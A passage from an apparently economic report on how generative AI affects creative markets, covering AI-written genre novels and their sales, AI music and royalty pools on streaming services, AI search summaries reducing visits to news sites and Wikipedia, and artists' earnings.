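Chakrabarty and colleagues define dilution partly as a fall in revenue per book. From the first quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026, the number of titles selling at least one copy per quarter grew 19.2-fold and quarterly revenue grew 8.9-fold, so revenue per selling title fell by more than half.

This comparison makes the problem look worse than it is, because the sample contains only books released since January 2023. All of them were new in the first quarter, but most were old by 2026, and novels usually sell best when they come out. Suppose 100 books appear each quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. By the thirteenth quarter, the number of titles has grown 13-fold and quarterly revenue has grown only 2.2-fold, even though each new book sells as well as the earlier ones did.

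To compare older and newer books more fairly, Chakrabarty and colleagues also measured each book's revenue from advance orders and the first 90 days after release. Between the 2023 and 2025 releases, revenue per selling book fell in six of the eight genres. Among books with no AI text, it fell in seven, so the decline was not simply due to poorly selling AI books lowering the average.

The exception was the genre that combines fantasy, the supernatural and horror, where AI had spread latest and least. There, books without AI text earned 35 percent more revenue per book than before. The researchers take this as evidence against a general slump, which should have hit this genre too.

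Their argument is reasonable but not conclusive. Four of the eight genres are kinds of romance, so a change in romance readers' habits could have lowered revenue in half of them. Revenue per book rose in 2024, for books with and without AI text, before falling in 2025, although AI books were spreading throughout. Nobody randomly assigned AI to some genres, and there was no equivalent of the image site's closed markets. The timing and the pattern across genres fit dilution, but other changes in the market could have produced some of the fall.

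### The effect of subscriptions

About half of the e-books that Reimers and Waldfogel sampled are available through Kindle Unlimited, an Amazon subscription that costs about $12 a month and lets subscribers borrow these books at no extra charge. AI books did better in genres where more titles were in the programme. In those genres, the lead of books without AI text over books with substantial AI text was 8.5 percentage points smaller in share of sales and 8.4 points smaller in revenue.

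Chakrabarty and colleagues reason that all these books compete for the same subscribers' borrowing, so each additional AI book can take readers from the others. Subscriptions also make it less risky to try an unknown author. Someone who buys a dull romance for $5 has lost the money, but a subscriber can drop it after ten pages and borrow another. A low price is no advantage when every book is free to borrow, so AI books must be gaining in some other way. This lower risk may be part of it.

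But the study compares only a handful of genres, and their readers may differ in other ways. People who finish several romances a week have more reason to subscribe, and may also be less particular about each book. The sales data don't separate borrowing from buying, so the study can't show directly what subscribers chose.

That also makes the revenue figures uncertain. Chakrabarty and colleagues multiplied each book's recorded sales by its price, so if the sales figures include borrowed copies, the revenue includes money that no reader paid for that book. The $643,000 they report for the most successful AI book is therefore best read as a measure of its popularity. The author also earned less than that, because the figure is before Amazon's commission.

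### Detection errors and hidden authorship

According to Pangram's own tests, the version used for the novels wrongly flags 0.04 percent of human texts and misses 0.14 percent of machine ones. The detector checks each novel in many pieces, and one flagged piece is enough to remove the novel from the "no AI text" group, so even a low error rate can matter. With 200 pieces and a 0.04 percent risk for each, about 8 percent of entirely human novels would end up in the "light AI" group. Hardly any would be classed as "substantial" by mistake, since more than a quarter of their pieces would have to be flagged.

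Missed AI text is probably a bigger problem. In the earlier experiment with imitations of famous authors, Pangram flagged only 3 percent of the passages by fine-tuned models. Novelists who fine-tune a model on good books could therefore be in the "no AI text" group, and if their books sell well, the study understates how well AI work competes. The study of all e-books could also miss AI text later in a book because it checked only the opening pages, which an author may have written or revised with special care.

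The choice of 25 percent as the cutoff for "substantial" AI text matters less. Books with more than 10 percent AI text make up 25 percent of titles and 16 percent of sales, while those with more than half make up 15 percent of titles and 8 percent of sales. Books with more AI text tend to sell worse whichever cutoff is used.

Buyers weren't told whether any of the 14,419 books contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to disclose AI-generated text to the company but doesn't pass this information on to customers, so the sales can't show what readers would choose if they knew. Traditional publishers can cancel a book before releasing it, a check that self-published books don't have. In 2026 Hachette cancelled the horror novel *Shy Girl* after an independent analysis found that it was largely AI-generated.

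### Why images and books came out differently

Part of the disagreement about books comes from failing to separate the number of releases from authors' earnings. Human authors can publish as many books as before and earn less from each. Caves observed that artists will work for less than they could make elsewhere, which suggests that authors would keep publishing for at least a while after their earnings fell.

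The two studies still conflict, because Reimers and Waldfogel also found that human-written books were about as widely read in 2025 as before AI, whereas Chakrabarty and colleagues found that they earned less. The first study covers e-books of all kinds, including traditionally published ones, and uses projected ratings. The second covers self-published genre fiction and uses recorded sales from the first months. Self-published romance may be where AI has done the most damage, and for those authors the sales records are the better evidence.

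Images and books also differ in how people choose them. An editor can see in a second whether a stock image will do, so it hardly matters that the seller is new. Readers of novels rely on ratings and familiar names, and most AI books come from authors who have neither. This gives established novelists some protection that stock photographers lack, but it will weaken as AI-using authors build a following.

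Chakrabarty and colleagues conclude that AI reshaped the book market through sheer volume, "without competing on quality at all". Volume explains much of what has happened so far, since AI books sell poorly on average and gain their share by being numerous. But it doesn't explain the biggest successes. The author name that earned the most from AI books brought in $1.7 million in revenue over a year with only eight titles. Readers must have liked something about those books, or at least about their packaging and promotion.

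The study measured how much of each book consists of rare phrases, such as "The question circled his mind like a vulture", that are at least five words long and also appear in a few other books but nowhere in a huge sample of the web. Among the 200 top-earning books of each kind, these phrases made up 42 percent of the text in books with substantial AI and 37 percent in those without, compared with 19 percent in novels recognised by major literary prizes. The AI books that earned more also contained more of these phrases. This suggests that the best-selling AI books are close to what genre readers already buy. It doesn't measure copying from people, because some of the matching phrases may come from other AI books.

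The technology has also changed since these sales. The image data end in 2024, and every novel in the sample was on sale by March 2026, so none of the novels could have been written with the models people use in late 2026.

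## Who gets heard when supply has no limit?

AI now makes about half of the new tracks uploaded to the streaming service Deezer, but very few of them find an audience. Nobody can listen to more than a tiny fraction of the music already available, so search results, playlists and automatic recommendations largely determine which artists get heard. Most streaming services pay artists from a shared pot. A popular AI track can therefore reduce human musicians' income even if people play their songs as much as before.

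### More songs, the same number of hours

In a 1971 essay, the economist Herbert Simon argued that information uses up its recipients' attention, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". Someone with two hours a day for music can play about 40 three-minute songs. Spotify had about 2 million tracks in 2008. It now has about 250 million, according to *The AI Music Streaming Flood* (Ingham, 2026), but that listener still has time for only about 40 songs a day.

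Total listening still grows as more people subscribe. Luminate put the growth in global audio streams at 9.6 percent in 2025. But *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (Music Business Worldwide, 2026) reports that the number of tracks rose by 37.9 million, or about 18 percent. The average track therefore got about 7 percent fewer plays. By the article's calculation, 55.3 million tracks had no plays. Deezer identified 13.4 million AI tracks that year, so most of the unplayed music was probably made by people.

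In Zhang and Zhang's model, the clutter of AI work makes every buyer worse off. Streaming listeners avoid most of this harm because they never come across those 55 million tracks. The clutter harms new musicians more. Fans can search for an artist they already know, but an unknown singer has to get onto a playlist or into people's recommendations. Spotify's co-chief executive Gustav Söderström told investors in April 2026 that the growing supply of AI music was good for the company because it makes recommendation more important.

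### Deezer's count

Since January 2025, Deezer has used software to check music for traces that AI generators leave in the sound. The table shows the results. The April 2026 figures come from The Star's *AI-generated music now makes up 44% of new songs on Deezer*, the June figures from Deezer's *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026), and the October figures from Wendel's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026).

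| Date | AI tracks per day | Share of new uploads |
|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | about 10,000 | about 10% |
| November 2025 | 50,000 | 34% |
| April 2026 | about 75,000 | 44% |
| June 2026 | about 90,000 | over 50% at peak |
| October 2026 | nearly 90,000 | over 50% on peak days |

Ingham calculates from Deezer's figures that people uploaded about 90,000 tracks a day in January 2025 and 95,000 in April 2026, so nearly all the growth in uploads came from AI. By then the total was about 170,000 tracks a day, which would take almost a year to play at three minutes each.

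The daily count barely changed between June and October, so growth may have stopped, but another Deezer figure makes this less certain. The company says it found more than 42 million AI tracks between January 2025 and August 2026. Subtracting the 13.4 million from 2025 leaves over 28 million for eight months, or nearly 120,000 a day, though the total may include older tracks that Deezer identified only later.

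AI tracks get only 1 to 3 percent of streams on Deezer, and the company judged up to 85 percent of those streams fraudulent in 2025. In streaming fraud, someone uploads tracks and has automated accounts play them to collect royalties. AI makes this easier by supplying the many songs a fraudster needs to avoid suspicion, since a million plays are harder to spot when spread across a thousand songs than when they all go to one song by an unknown singer.

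If 85 percent of plays of AI tracks are fake, plays by real people make up only 0.15 to 0.45 percent of all streams. Deezer found that 8 percent of all streams on its service were fraudulent, and on these figures AI tracks account for between a tenth and a third of the fraudulent ones.

Deezer concludes that the main purpose of uploading AI music is fraud, but its figures don't show this because they describe plays rather than uploaders. A few people with thousands of automated accounts could generate most plays, while most uploaders are hobbyists whose songs nobody hears.

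### Does the low share mean that people don't want AI music?

Deezer keeps AI tracks out of its automatic recommendations and editors' playlists, and says this is why they get a low share of streams. Listeners can still search for an AI song or follow a link to one. The figure therefore measures how much people listen to AI music they find without Deezer's help, not how much they would listen if Deezer recommended it.

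Comparing AI music's half of new uploads with its 1 to 3 percent of streams is also misleading, because people spend much of their listening time on older music and artists they already know, and most new songs by unknown humans go unheard too. A fairer comparison would be between new AI tracks and new tracks by unknown human artists that have the same chance of being recommended.

People who come from other services provide some evidence from outside Deezer's filter. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) reports that nearly 57 percent of the more than 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October 2026 already had at least one AI track in their playlists. That could happen even if AI tracks were rare. If each person had saved 500 tracks and the AI ones were scattered at random, only about one track in 600 would have to be AI. AI music may therefore still be a tiny part of what these people play.

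Spotify studied the tracks that listeners skipped, ignored or asked not to hear, and reported that these were consistently "slop or spam" (Paul, 2026, *Spotify Removes 75 Million Songs Identified as ‘AI-Generated Slop or Spam’*). It has kept 50 million such tracks out of recommendations. But Spotify also uses listeners' reactions to decide what counts as slop, so the finding is partly circular. The category also includes duplicates and very short tracks, which can be made without AI. A better test would recommend unlabelled AI tracks to a random group of listeners and compare how often they skip those with how often they skip new human tracks.

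### AI acts with large audiences

Some AI acts have done well where services did not hold them back. *Generative AI in Music, Film & TV* (Schomer, 2026) lists 14 of them with their American audio and video streams up to late February 2026. Together they had about 522 million streams, including 117 million for Xania Monet and 71 million for the country act Breaking Rust. Schomer describes this as roughly in line with typical emerging artists. Kapwing, which sells AI editing software, estimates that the ten biggest AI acts have earned $6.1 million on Spotify and YouTube (Paste, *10 biggest AI music artists have made $6.1 million*).

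The acts' first jumps in streaming came around the time of improvements to Suno, the music generator that several of them reportedly use. Better songs may have attracted more listeners, but Schomer notes that automatic playlists and recommendations could also explain the growth. Both explanations can be right, since streaming services recommend a song to more people when listeners play it to the end.

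The biggest hit so far, the synth-pop song "Rubberz", was released under a human's name, that of the Los Angeles rapper Fenix Flexin. It reached number 58 on the Billboard Hot 100, the main American singles chart. He and his producer denied that AI had made it. Stereogum's *Treblo Appears To Confirm Fenix Flexin's "Rubberz" Is The First AI-Generated Hot* (2026) reports that the music generator Treblo then released a tool for recognising its own output, which classed the song as "very likely Treblo". Treblo's co-founder said that someone appeared to have used its model to find a sound that millions of people liked.

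"Rubberz" shows that an AI song can become a hit when a known artist releases it and denies using AI. Some listeners suspected AI before the release, and the song stayed popular as the evidence of AI use grew. As with the Goncourt affair, the argument over AI may have attracted some of the audience.

Charts have started to act as gatekeepers too. Australia's official chart has excluded wholly AI-generated tracks since 31 August 2026, according to DW's *Australia's music chart bars fully AI-generated music* (2026). Musicians may welcome the rule, but it means the chart can no longer show how popular AI music is in Australia.

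Spotify changed its policy in September 2026 and now puts an "AI Persona" badge on artists whose public identity appears to be AI-generated. By default, it also leaves them out of recommendations. Spotify says the badge is about who the artist appears to be, not how the music was made. A real rapper who releases an AI-generated song can therefore still be recommended, while a musician who plays every note but appears under a photorealistic AI-generated face may not be. YouTube Music has so far taken the milder step of introducing labels, according to *Spotify’s war on AI slop has already wiped tens of millions* (McNeal, 2026).

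The new policy could help settle whether acts like Xania Monet grew mainly through recommendations or through fans who seek them out. If an act's streams collapse after Spotify stops recommending it, recommendations were bringing in most of its listeners.

### Sharing one pot of money

Spotify, Apple Music and several other services divide royalties in proportion to streams, as Michigan Public's *AI music is flooding streaming platforms* explains. An artist with 1 percent of all streams gets 1 percent of the money. As with Kindle Unlimited, subscribers pay the same however much they use the service, so extra listening doesn't increase the total royalties.

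Suppose the pot is $1 million and people play human music 100 million times. Human artists receive the whole $1 million, or one cent per stream. Now suppose people also play AI tracks 25 million times, and no new subscribers join. Each stream now earns 0.8 cents. Human artists get $800,000, though people played their music just as often, and the other $200,000 goes to whoever uploaded the AI tracks.

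| | Pot | Human streams | AI streams | Human artists receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI music | $1,000,000 | 100 million | 0 | $1,000,000 |
| AI adds to listening | $1,000,000 | 100 million | 25 million | $800,000 |
| AI replaces human music | $1,000,000 | 75 million | 25 million | $750,000 |
| AI adds to listening and revenue | $1,100,000 | 100 million | 25 million | $880,000 |

Human artists lose almost as much when AI adds to listening as when it takes a quarter of their audience. If AI adds to listening, they would keep their $1 million only if the royalty pot grew by 25 percent, as fast as total streams.

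AI songs take royalties from human artists only when they are played. Since 2024, Spotify has paid nothing for tracks with fewer than 1,000 plays in twelve months, and it shares that money among other tracks. Even a million AI songs that nobody hears therefore take nothing from the royalties that a single AI hit would reduce.

Human artists on Deezer currently lose very little to AI tracks. The company removes fraudulent streams before it divides the royalties, which leaves AI tracks with less than half a percent of the streams that earn money. Deezer cites a forecast by CISAC, a confederation of authors' societies, and the consultancy PMP Strategy that AI will put nearly 25 percent of creators' revenue at risk by 2028. AI tracks would need nearly a quarter of all paid streams to take that much from royalties alone. Human artists could be losing more on Spotify, which still pays royalties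 on legitimate AI streams.

Dividing royalties by streams also gives heavy listeners more influence over where the money goes. Someone who plays 20 songs a day generates about 600 streams a month, while someone who plays two-minute tracks of rain or soft piano for eight hours every night generates 7,200. Both pay the same subscription, but the second listener's choices count twelve times as much. Machine-made background music could therefore take a large share of royalties even if it is nobody's favourite.

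### When the machine's music is better

Listeners lose nothing when a service keeps bad AI music out of recommendations, since they would have skipped it anyway. In *Music platforms are betting on human slop*, Geudens (2026) argues that services can already penalize spam and poor songs, so excluding artists for being AI protects a class of producers rather than listeners' taste. His argument gets stronger as AI music improves, because a service that demotes whatever people skip already filters out bad AI songs, and a separate rule against AI mainly affects the good ones.

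The best reply is that skip rates measure something close to blind preference. People may enjoy a song and still object when they learn that AI made it. Schomer reports that in late 2025, the share of American consumers who were less interested in music if they knew AI had made it was 20 percentage points higher than the share who were more interested, up from 13 in May. But a clear label would let those people avoid AI songs while services still recommended them to everyone else. A service that wants to justify hiding popular AI songs from everyone by default also has to argue that musicians' income matters, or that most listeners would rather not have to check labels.

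A service that hides AI music will lose some subscribers if they come to prefer it. Suno already has around 2 million subscribers, and both Suno and its rival Udio are becoming places to stream and share music as well as generate it. If a tenth of subscribers left the service in the example and the pot shrank in proportion, it would fall from $1 million to $900,000, and human artists would lose income even though the service had no AI tracks.

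AI that makes better music than people do might also make it for a single listener. A recommendation system can only choose from existing songs, while a generator can make a lullaby with a child's name in it, or 41 minutes of music that exactly matches a runner's pace. The gain is probably largest for unusual requests like these, because someone who wants an ordinary love song can already choose from thousands. Spotify has already unveiled "Personal Podcasts", according to Tubefilter's *Spotify is cracking down on AI slop* (2026).

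Adler's theory of stardom suggests a limit on how far music made for one listener can replace hits. If people enjoy music more when they can talk about it with others, a song only one person has heard lacks part of what makes a hit enjoyable. Music made for one listener should compete most with music for sleeping, working and exercising, and least with the stars whose concerts people attend together.

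Under Spotify's present rules, a song must reach 1,000 plays to earn royalties. Few songs made for one listener would do so, so most would earn nothing and the money would go to other music. In the example, human artists would keep the full $1 million even if personal AI music took a quarter of their listening. That is unlikely to last, because the size of the royalty pot depends on what record companies can demand from Spotify. They could demand less if subscribers spent much of their time on music that the companies didn't supply.

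### Services that make the music they recommend

Spotify is also developing a tool, licensed by Universal Music Group, that lets users make AI remixes and covers of existing songs. Its other co-chief executive, Alex Norström, told investors that one song could become 10,000 or 100,000, and the company confirmed that all its users would be able to hear the results. Kołodziej (2026) asks in the title of *Is Spotify Guarding Against One Type of AI Market Distortion* whether the company is profiting from one kind of AI distortion while policing another.

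An anonymous AI act pays nothing to the musicians whose work its generator learned from, unless the generator's owner has a licence, while a licensed remix is supposed to earn money for the original artist. Schomer describes this as a new source of royalties but says few details of the payments are public. If remixes draw on the same pool of royalties as other songs, a singer whose music people often remix could gain at the expense of one whose music they don't.

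The conflict of interest is stronger when a service owns its generator outright. If the 25 million AI streams in the example were of the service's own tracks, and it could keep their share of the pot, it would get $200,000 back. Each time it recommended one of its own tracks instead of a human song, it would save another 0.8 cents, even if the listener liked both equally. Record companies could forbid this in their contracts, but musicians outside the service can't see how it ranks songs.

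Better machine music would make such favouritism harder to detect. Listeners would skip a service's own songs if they were poor, and might eventually leave, but they would have no reason to complain if the songs were good. The service could truthfully say that it was recommending what people enjoyed. To detect favouritism, an outsider would need to compare how often the service recommended its own songs with how often it recommended human songs that listeners finished at the same rate.

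## What happens to news, reference works and other information?

Google users click on far fewer links when an AI-written answer appears above the search results, and they are just as satisfied. The newspapers, encyclopedias and forums that supplied the facts lose those visits, which many of them need for income or new contributors. If AI answers keep improving, fewer people may be paid to find things out, and the answers could then go out of date.

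Most people read news reports and reference articles only for the information, so a good machine summary can replace them, though it can't replace a novel. Few of these readers will pay extra for a human author.

### Why someone has to be rewarded for finding things out

Jiasun Li (2024) argues in *Is Generative AI an Existential Threat to Human Creatives?* that AI can't take over completely. He adapts a 1980 argument about financial markets by the economists Sanford Grossman and Joseph Stiglitz. Suppose share prices always reflected everything anyone could find out about a company. An investor who spent $10,000 on research would gain nothing, because everyone else could get the same information free from the price. Nobody would do research, so prices would have no information to reflect. Prices must therefore stay slightly wrong, by enough to reward the people who do research.

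In Li's version, AI takes the place of the price. It learns from what people have made and passes that on cheaply. If AI met everyone's needs, nobody would bear the cost of making anything new, and AI would have only outdated material to learn from.

In his model, each person either creates content for their own use or gets it from AI. Suppose a person's own content is worth $10 to them and costs $4 to make. AI content costs $1, and its value rises in proportion to the share of people who create, from nothing if nobody does to $10 if everyone does. When everyone creates, each person gains $6, but anyone who switched to AI would gain $9. People therefore switch, which makes AI content worse, until only 70 percent still create. AI content is then worth $7, so either choice gains a person $6.

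In the model, some people always keep creating, but the number could be tiny. If AI could produce content worth $7 after learning from 3 percent of people, only 3 percent would create. George Mason University's *What a seminal economics paper tells us about the future of creativity* quotes Li as saying "you can argue over what the equilibrium point is". Li's paper states that cheaper AI would raise the share of people who create, but under his equation the share would fall. In the example, it would fall from 70 to 65 percent if AI content cost $0.50.

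### Where the analogy holds and where it fails

The analogy works best when a discovery rewards the person who makes it, even if everyone else learns of it later. An investor who hears first about a factory fire can trade on the news. Li's creators similarly get the full $10 from their own work without needing customers.

A newspaper needs customers. Suppose an investigation of a city's water supply costs $5,000 and is worth $1 to each of 10,000 residents. The investigation is worth twice what it costs, but no single resident would pay for it, and if a chatbot passes on the findings, the newspaper can't collect the money from all of them either. In this case, the supply of investigations could fall to zero.

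Stiglitz has since studied this case in *The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem* (Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet, 2025). In the paper, news outlets earn money from visits, and AI services and other platforms take a share of people's attention. Old news loses its value, so outlets must keep producing more, which requires existing knowledge. If the stock of information falls too low, it can't recover.

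With the illustrative values Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet used to draw their charts, the stock settles at 6.2 units when AI and platforms take 20 percent of attention, 5.0 units at 40 percent and 3.5 at 50 percent. Just above 50 percent it falls to zero, which they call an information collapse. Wei Li (2025), in *Discussion of "The impact of AI and digital platforms on the information ecosystem"*, objects that without even rough real-world numbers, readers can't judge how large the effects might be.

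In the model, AI's mistakes protect news outlets for now, because people who don't trust an answer still check the source. As AI gets more reliable, they have less reason to check. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet argue that a collapse requires only AI that is good enough at summarising, which could arrive well before AI that can do the reporting.

Other kinds of information depend less on visits. Wei Li points out that grants and intellectual property rights pay for much scientific research. A chatbot that explains a medical trial doesn't take away the trial's grant. Governments will keep publishing statistics and companies will keep announcing products, regardless of who reads about them.

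The argument also weakens if AI can investigate for itself. Jiasun Li assumes that AI can only rework what people have written, and acknowledges that his conclusion might not hold once AI can learn directly from the physical world. This assumption is already doubtful in fields such as mathematics, where a new result needs no observation of the world. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet note that AI has quickly answered questions that would have taken people years.

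An AI system that read every planning application and laboratory report in a city could discover things that no journalist had written about. If AI cut the cost of the water investigation from $5,000 to $50, fifty residents could fund it by paying $1 each. A chatbot company might also pay for the investigation so that it could offer better answers than its rivals. News could then survive without most reporters. Human reporters would still be hard to replace when only a few insiders know the facts and have to decide whom to trust with them.

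### How many visits do AI answers take?

The best measurement comes from an experiment in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026). In early 2026, 1,065 Americans installed a browser extension that recorded their Google searches for up to two weeks. The extension left the results unchanged for one group. It removed AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google shows with many results, for another group and moved the links up to fill the gap.

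Overviews appeared in about 42 percent of searches. In those searches, people clicked on an average of 0.61 ordinary links when the extension hid the overview and 0.38 when it didn't, a drop of 38 percent. In searches that triggered no overview, the two groups clicked about equally often, which suggests the groups were alike. If searches without overviews also lead to about 0.61 clicks each, overviews reduce total visits from Google's ordinary results by about 16 percent.

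People who saw overviews did not search more often to make up for the drop in clicks, and they clicked on as many advertisements as before. In a later ProMarket article, Agarwal and Sen put that drop at 39.8 percent and report that links inside the overviews received only about 8 percent of all clicks. The people who saw overviews and did click through stayed no longer than those in the other group, although Google says that overviews send websites better visitors.

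Participants whose overviews were hidden reported finding information just as easily and being just as satisfied with their searches. Overviews may therefore be worth little to users, though a survey taken two weeks later could easily miss a few seconds saved on each search.

An earlier comparison by Pew Research Center, reported by Fortune (2025), found that 8 percent of users who saw an AI summary clicked on an ordinary link, half the rate of users who saw no summary. But Google chooses which searches get a summary, and those searches might have led to fewer clicks anyway. The experiment avoids this problem and still finds a large effect.

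Wikipedia appears to have lost a smaller share of its visits. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan (2026), in *Impact of AI Search Summaries on Website Traffic*, compared about half a million English articles with the German and French versions of the same articles. Google made AI overviews standard in the United States in May 2024 but not in Germany or France until at least 2025. Through December 2024, visits from search engines to the English articles fell 5.45 percent relative to the German ones and 4.82 percent relative to the French, or about 100 million visits a month. Papers such as *When Search Eats the Web* (2026) still cite an older estimate of 15 percent.

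Only about 40 percent of English Wikipedia's traffic comes from the United States, so if American readers accounted for the whole drop, their visits from search engines fell by about 13 percent. But the result depends on English and European readership otherwise moving almost in parallel, and a fairly modest divergence could make it statistically insignificant. *What Wikipedia Reveals About AI Overviews And Web Traffic* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google also disputes the measure of visits.

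### Newspapers lose visits and block AI

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* (Zhao and Berman, 2025) reports that search visits to news sites held steady for a year and a half after ChatGPT appeared and began to fall only after Google's AI Overviews arrived. Google also changed its ranking system in August 2024, so the overviews may not explain the whole fall. A trade survey cited in *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026) found that the median premium publisher received 10 percent fewer visits from Google during eight weeks in mid-2025 than a year earlier.

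Some publishers have lost much more. UCLA Anderson Review reports that Business Insider's search traffic fell 55 percent between April 2022 and April 2025, and that it cut 21 percent of its staff. AI overviews can't have caused the whole decline, because about two of those three years came before they launched. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic".

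About 75 percent of the top publishers that Zhao and Berman studied told AI companies' crawlers, the programs that collect web pages, to stay away. In the six weeks after a publisher did this, visits to its site fell about 7 percent compared with publishers that hadn't. A smaller panel that tracked only human visitors showed a similar but less certain drop. Zhao and Berman suggest that AI answers stopped mentioning these publishers, so fewer people thought of visiting them. Six weeks seems very fast for that to happen, and publishers that expected to lose readers may have been quicker to block crawlers.

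Publishers added images and interactive features to their pages, which are harder for chatbots to reproduce, but did not produce more text. They also did not hire fewer journalists, and editorial jobs made up a growing share of their vacancies. This is some evidence against a collapse in reporting, but Zhao and Berman focused on the period before May 2024, when search visits had not yet fallen.

Blocking AI crawlers could also make AI answers worse. *When Search Eats the Web* notes that about 25 percent of the thousand most popular websites restrict them, compared with 10 percent of the top million. In its model, the best publishers leave first, and AI answers draw increasingly on those that remain.

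### Are people still adding new knowledge?

Programmers answer one another's questions on Stack Overflow. A 2024 study by del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs found that activity there fell about 25 percent within six months of ChatGPT's release, compared with similar Russian and Chinese sites, whose users had less access to ChatGPT. The remaining posts were rated no better than before, so programmers weren't taking only their trivial questions to the chatbot.

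When a programmer asks a chatbot a question in private, other people can't find the answer and later AI models can't learn from it. This matters most for new software, which few people have written about. But AI can read the manual, run the code and check whether its answer works, so it may need fewer human answers than it once did.

Reddit's programming groups had no comparable decline, and *Good Question!* (2026) links this to their stronger social ties. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan also cite a study in which Reddit communities gained comments and commenters after exposure to AI Overviews, which link to Reddit especially often. Sites where people come for company as well as answers seem better protected from decline.

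Wikipedia recruits its unpaid volunteers from its readers. A reader corrects a mistake and sometimes keeps editing. *Wikipedia at 25* (Henner, 2026), by a former chair of the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs the site, reports that new registrations across the foundation's projects fell from 317,000 a month in 2016 to 202,000 in 2025. Edits rose 37 percent over the same period. The fall in registrations began years before ChatGPT, so AI can't have started it, but Henner writes that AI has sped it up.

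*The Evolution of Coordination in a Collective Intelligence System* (Reeves, Świeczkowska and colleagues, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from English Wikipedia's full editing record up to July 2025. It found some short-term changes after ChatGPT's release but little evidence that the release altered long-run trends. According to Pew Research Center, Wikimedia reported in October 2025 that human page views were down about 8 percent on the previous year. This loss of readers may take longer to show up as a loss of editors.

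Counting contributions may also overstate how much people are writing. *When the Commons Appropriates a Large Language Model* (2026) cites evidence that AI generates a growing share of the text in new Wikipedia articles. English Wikipedia's editors voted in March 2026 to bar AI-generated text.

### Licensing deals

AI companies have started paying some of their sources. The Associated Press made a two-year agreement with OpenAI in 2023. In 2024, The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI's five-year deal with News Corp, the paper's parent company, could be worth more than $250 million. In 2025, the Journal reported that Amazon would pay The New York Times $20 million to $25 million a year. Wikimedia now charges companies such as Google and Meta for fast, reliable access to its articles, according to The New York Times' *Wikipedia Is Battling for the Soul of the Internet* (2026). The articles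 remain free to reuse.

Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan estimate that a publisher that relies on advertising would lose $11 million to $37 million a year if it lost as many visits as Wikipedia did. Deals of this size could therefore make up for a large fall in advertising income. However, Agarwal and Sen point out that they can't replace the visitors who might have become subscribers. Small publishers also have little power to negotiate a deal.

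News publishers' bargaining position is also weakened because they often cover the same events. If ten newspapers report the same strike, an AI company needs a licence from only one of them. A newspaper with an exclusive story is in a stronger position, but only until others repeat its findings, since copyright doesn't protect facts. Britain's competition regulator has proposed letting publishers opt out of Google's AI Overviews, but opting out wouldn't bring their readers back, because Google could still show an overview based on other sources and people would still click less.

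### Do readers trust news written by AI?

In the German surveys described earlier, people preferred a human author on every topic, though less strongly for traffic and weather. They would struggle to act on that preference unless AI-written news was labelled. *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) collected 2,318 judgments of news texts from 1,054 people, who couldn't reliably distinguish human writing from the work of six AI models, including small ones. The study measured whether people recognised AI news, and they might still trust it less if they knew AI had written it.

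Readers seem willing to accept AI-written news on routine subjects. A 2023 article quoted in Jiasun Li's paper describes four employees at News Corp Australia who used AI to produce 3,000 stories a week on local weather, fuel prices and traffic. The article credits these stories with a surge in subscriptions, but gives no comparison that would show whether they caused it.

People were less accepting when AI replaced the links altogether. Agarwal and Sen sent a third group's searches to AI Mode, Google's chatbot-style search. Many participants dropped out, and others installed extensions to get around it. Some may have objected to the forced change more than to the AI.

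Worry about AI can also help established newspapers. Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet cite a 2025 field experiment in which greater concern about AI-generated misinformation lowered people's trust in news overall but increased demand for the most trusted sources. Those readers wanted someone reliable to vouch for the facts, and a newspaper could do that for an article written by AI if people checked it.

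## What happens to people who live by creative work?

Freelance writers, translators and illustrators have lost commissions since generative AI became widely available, but American statistics up to 2024 show no general fall in artists' earnings. AI can affect creators' livelihoods in four ways, some of which averages can hide. Clients may commission fewer pieces from people or pay less for each one, creators may produce more in the same time, and employers may offer fewer of the junior jobs in which people learn the trade.

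Suppose 100 illustrators each sell 10 pictures a month at $300, so each earns $3,000. AI then lets each illustrator make 20 a month. The price falls to $180, and clients buy 1,400 pictures a month instead of 1,000. Seventy illustrators can supply the whole market, earning $3,600 each, and the other thirty have no work. A survey of illustrators who still had work would show that average pay had risen 20 percent, although clients were spending 16 percent less on illustration.

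### American artists up to 2024

In *The Labor Market Effect of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Artists*, the economist Christos Makridis (2025) looked for such effects in national data by comparing artistic occupations that language models could affect a lot with those they could affect little. The *Journal of Cultural Economics* published the paper in 2026.

*AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*, an article for Gallup, gives some scores from a ranking of occupations by "exposure", an estimate of the share of their tasks that a language model could do or help with. Music directors and composers score 0.70, special-effects artists and animators 0.54, actors 0.18 and dancers 0.04. The pay and employment figures cover 2017 to 2024 and come from a government survey of employers and a household survey that includes the self-employed.

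After ChatGPT's release, earnings in the occupations more exposed to AI did about as well as in the others. The household survey shows them slightly higher in 2023, a gain that partly faded in 2024. Some estimates show weaker employment growth in the exposed occupations in 2023. About one in four artists told Gallup that they used AI frequently, compared with one in five workers overall, and artists were more likely than others to use it for ideas. In *Post-ChatGPT* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2026), Makridis concludes that AI has so far changed artists' tasks more than it has harmed their pay or jobs. He calls the earnings results only "somewhat positive" because they are very uncertain.

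Hours worked rose more clearly than earnings, which is less encouraging. An artist who works 5 percent longer for the same income earns nearly 5 percent less an hour. But hours began rising in 2022, and ChatGPT came out only at the end of that November, so it can't have started the rise.

The study could miss several kinds of harm. Its scores measure exposure to language models, so they are a poor guide to exposure to image generators or cloned voices. A voice actor, for example, is presumably counted as an actor and given a low score. If AI lowered every artist's pay equally, comparing more and less exposed artists would not detect the drop. And an illustrator who takes a job in a shop is no longer counted as an artist, like the thirty in the example.

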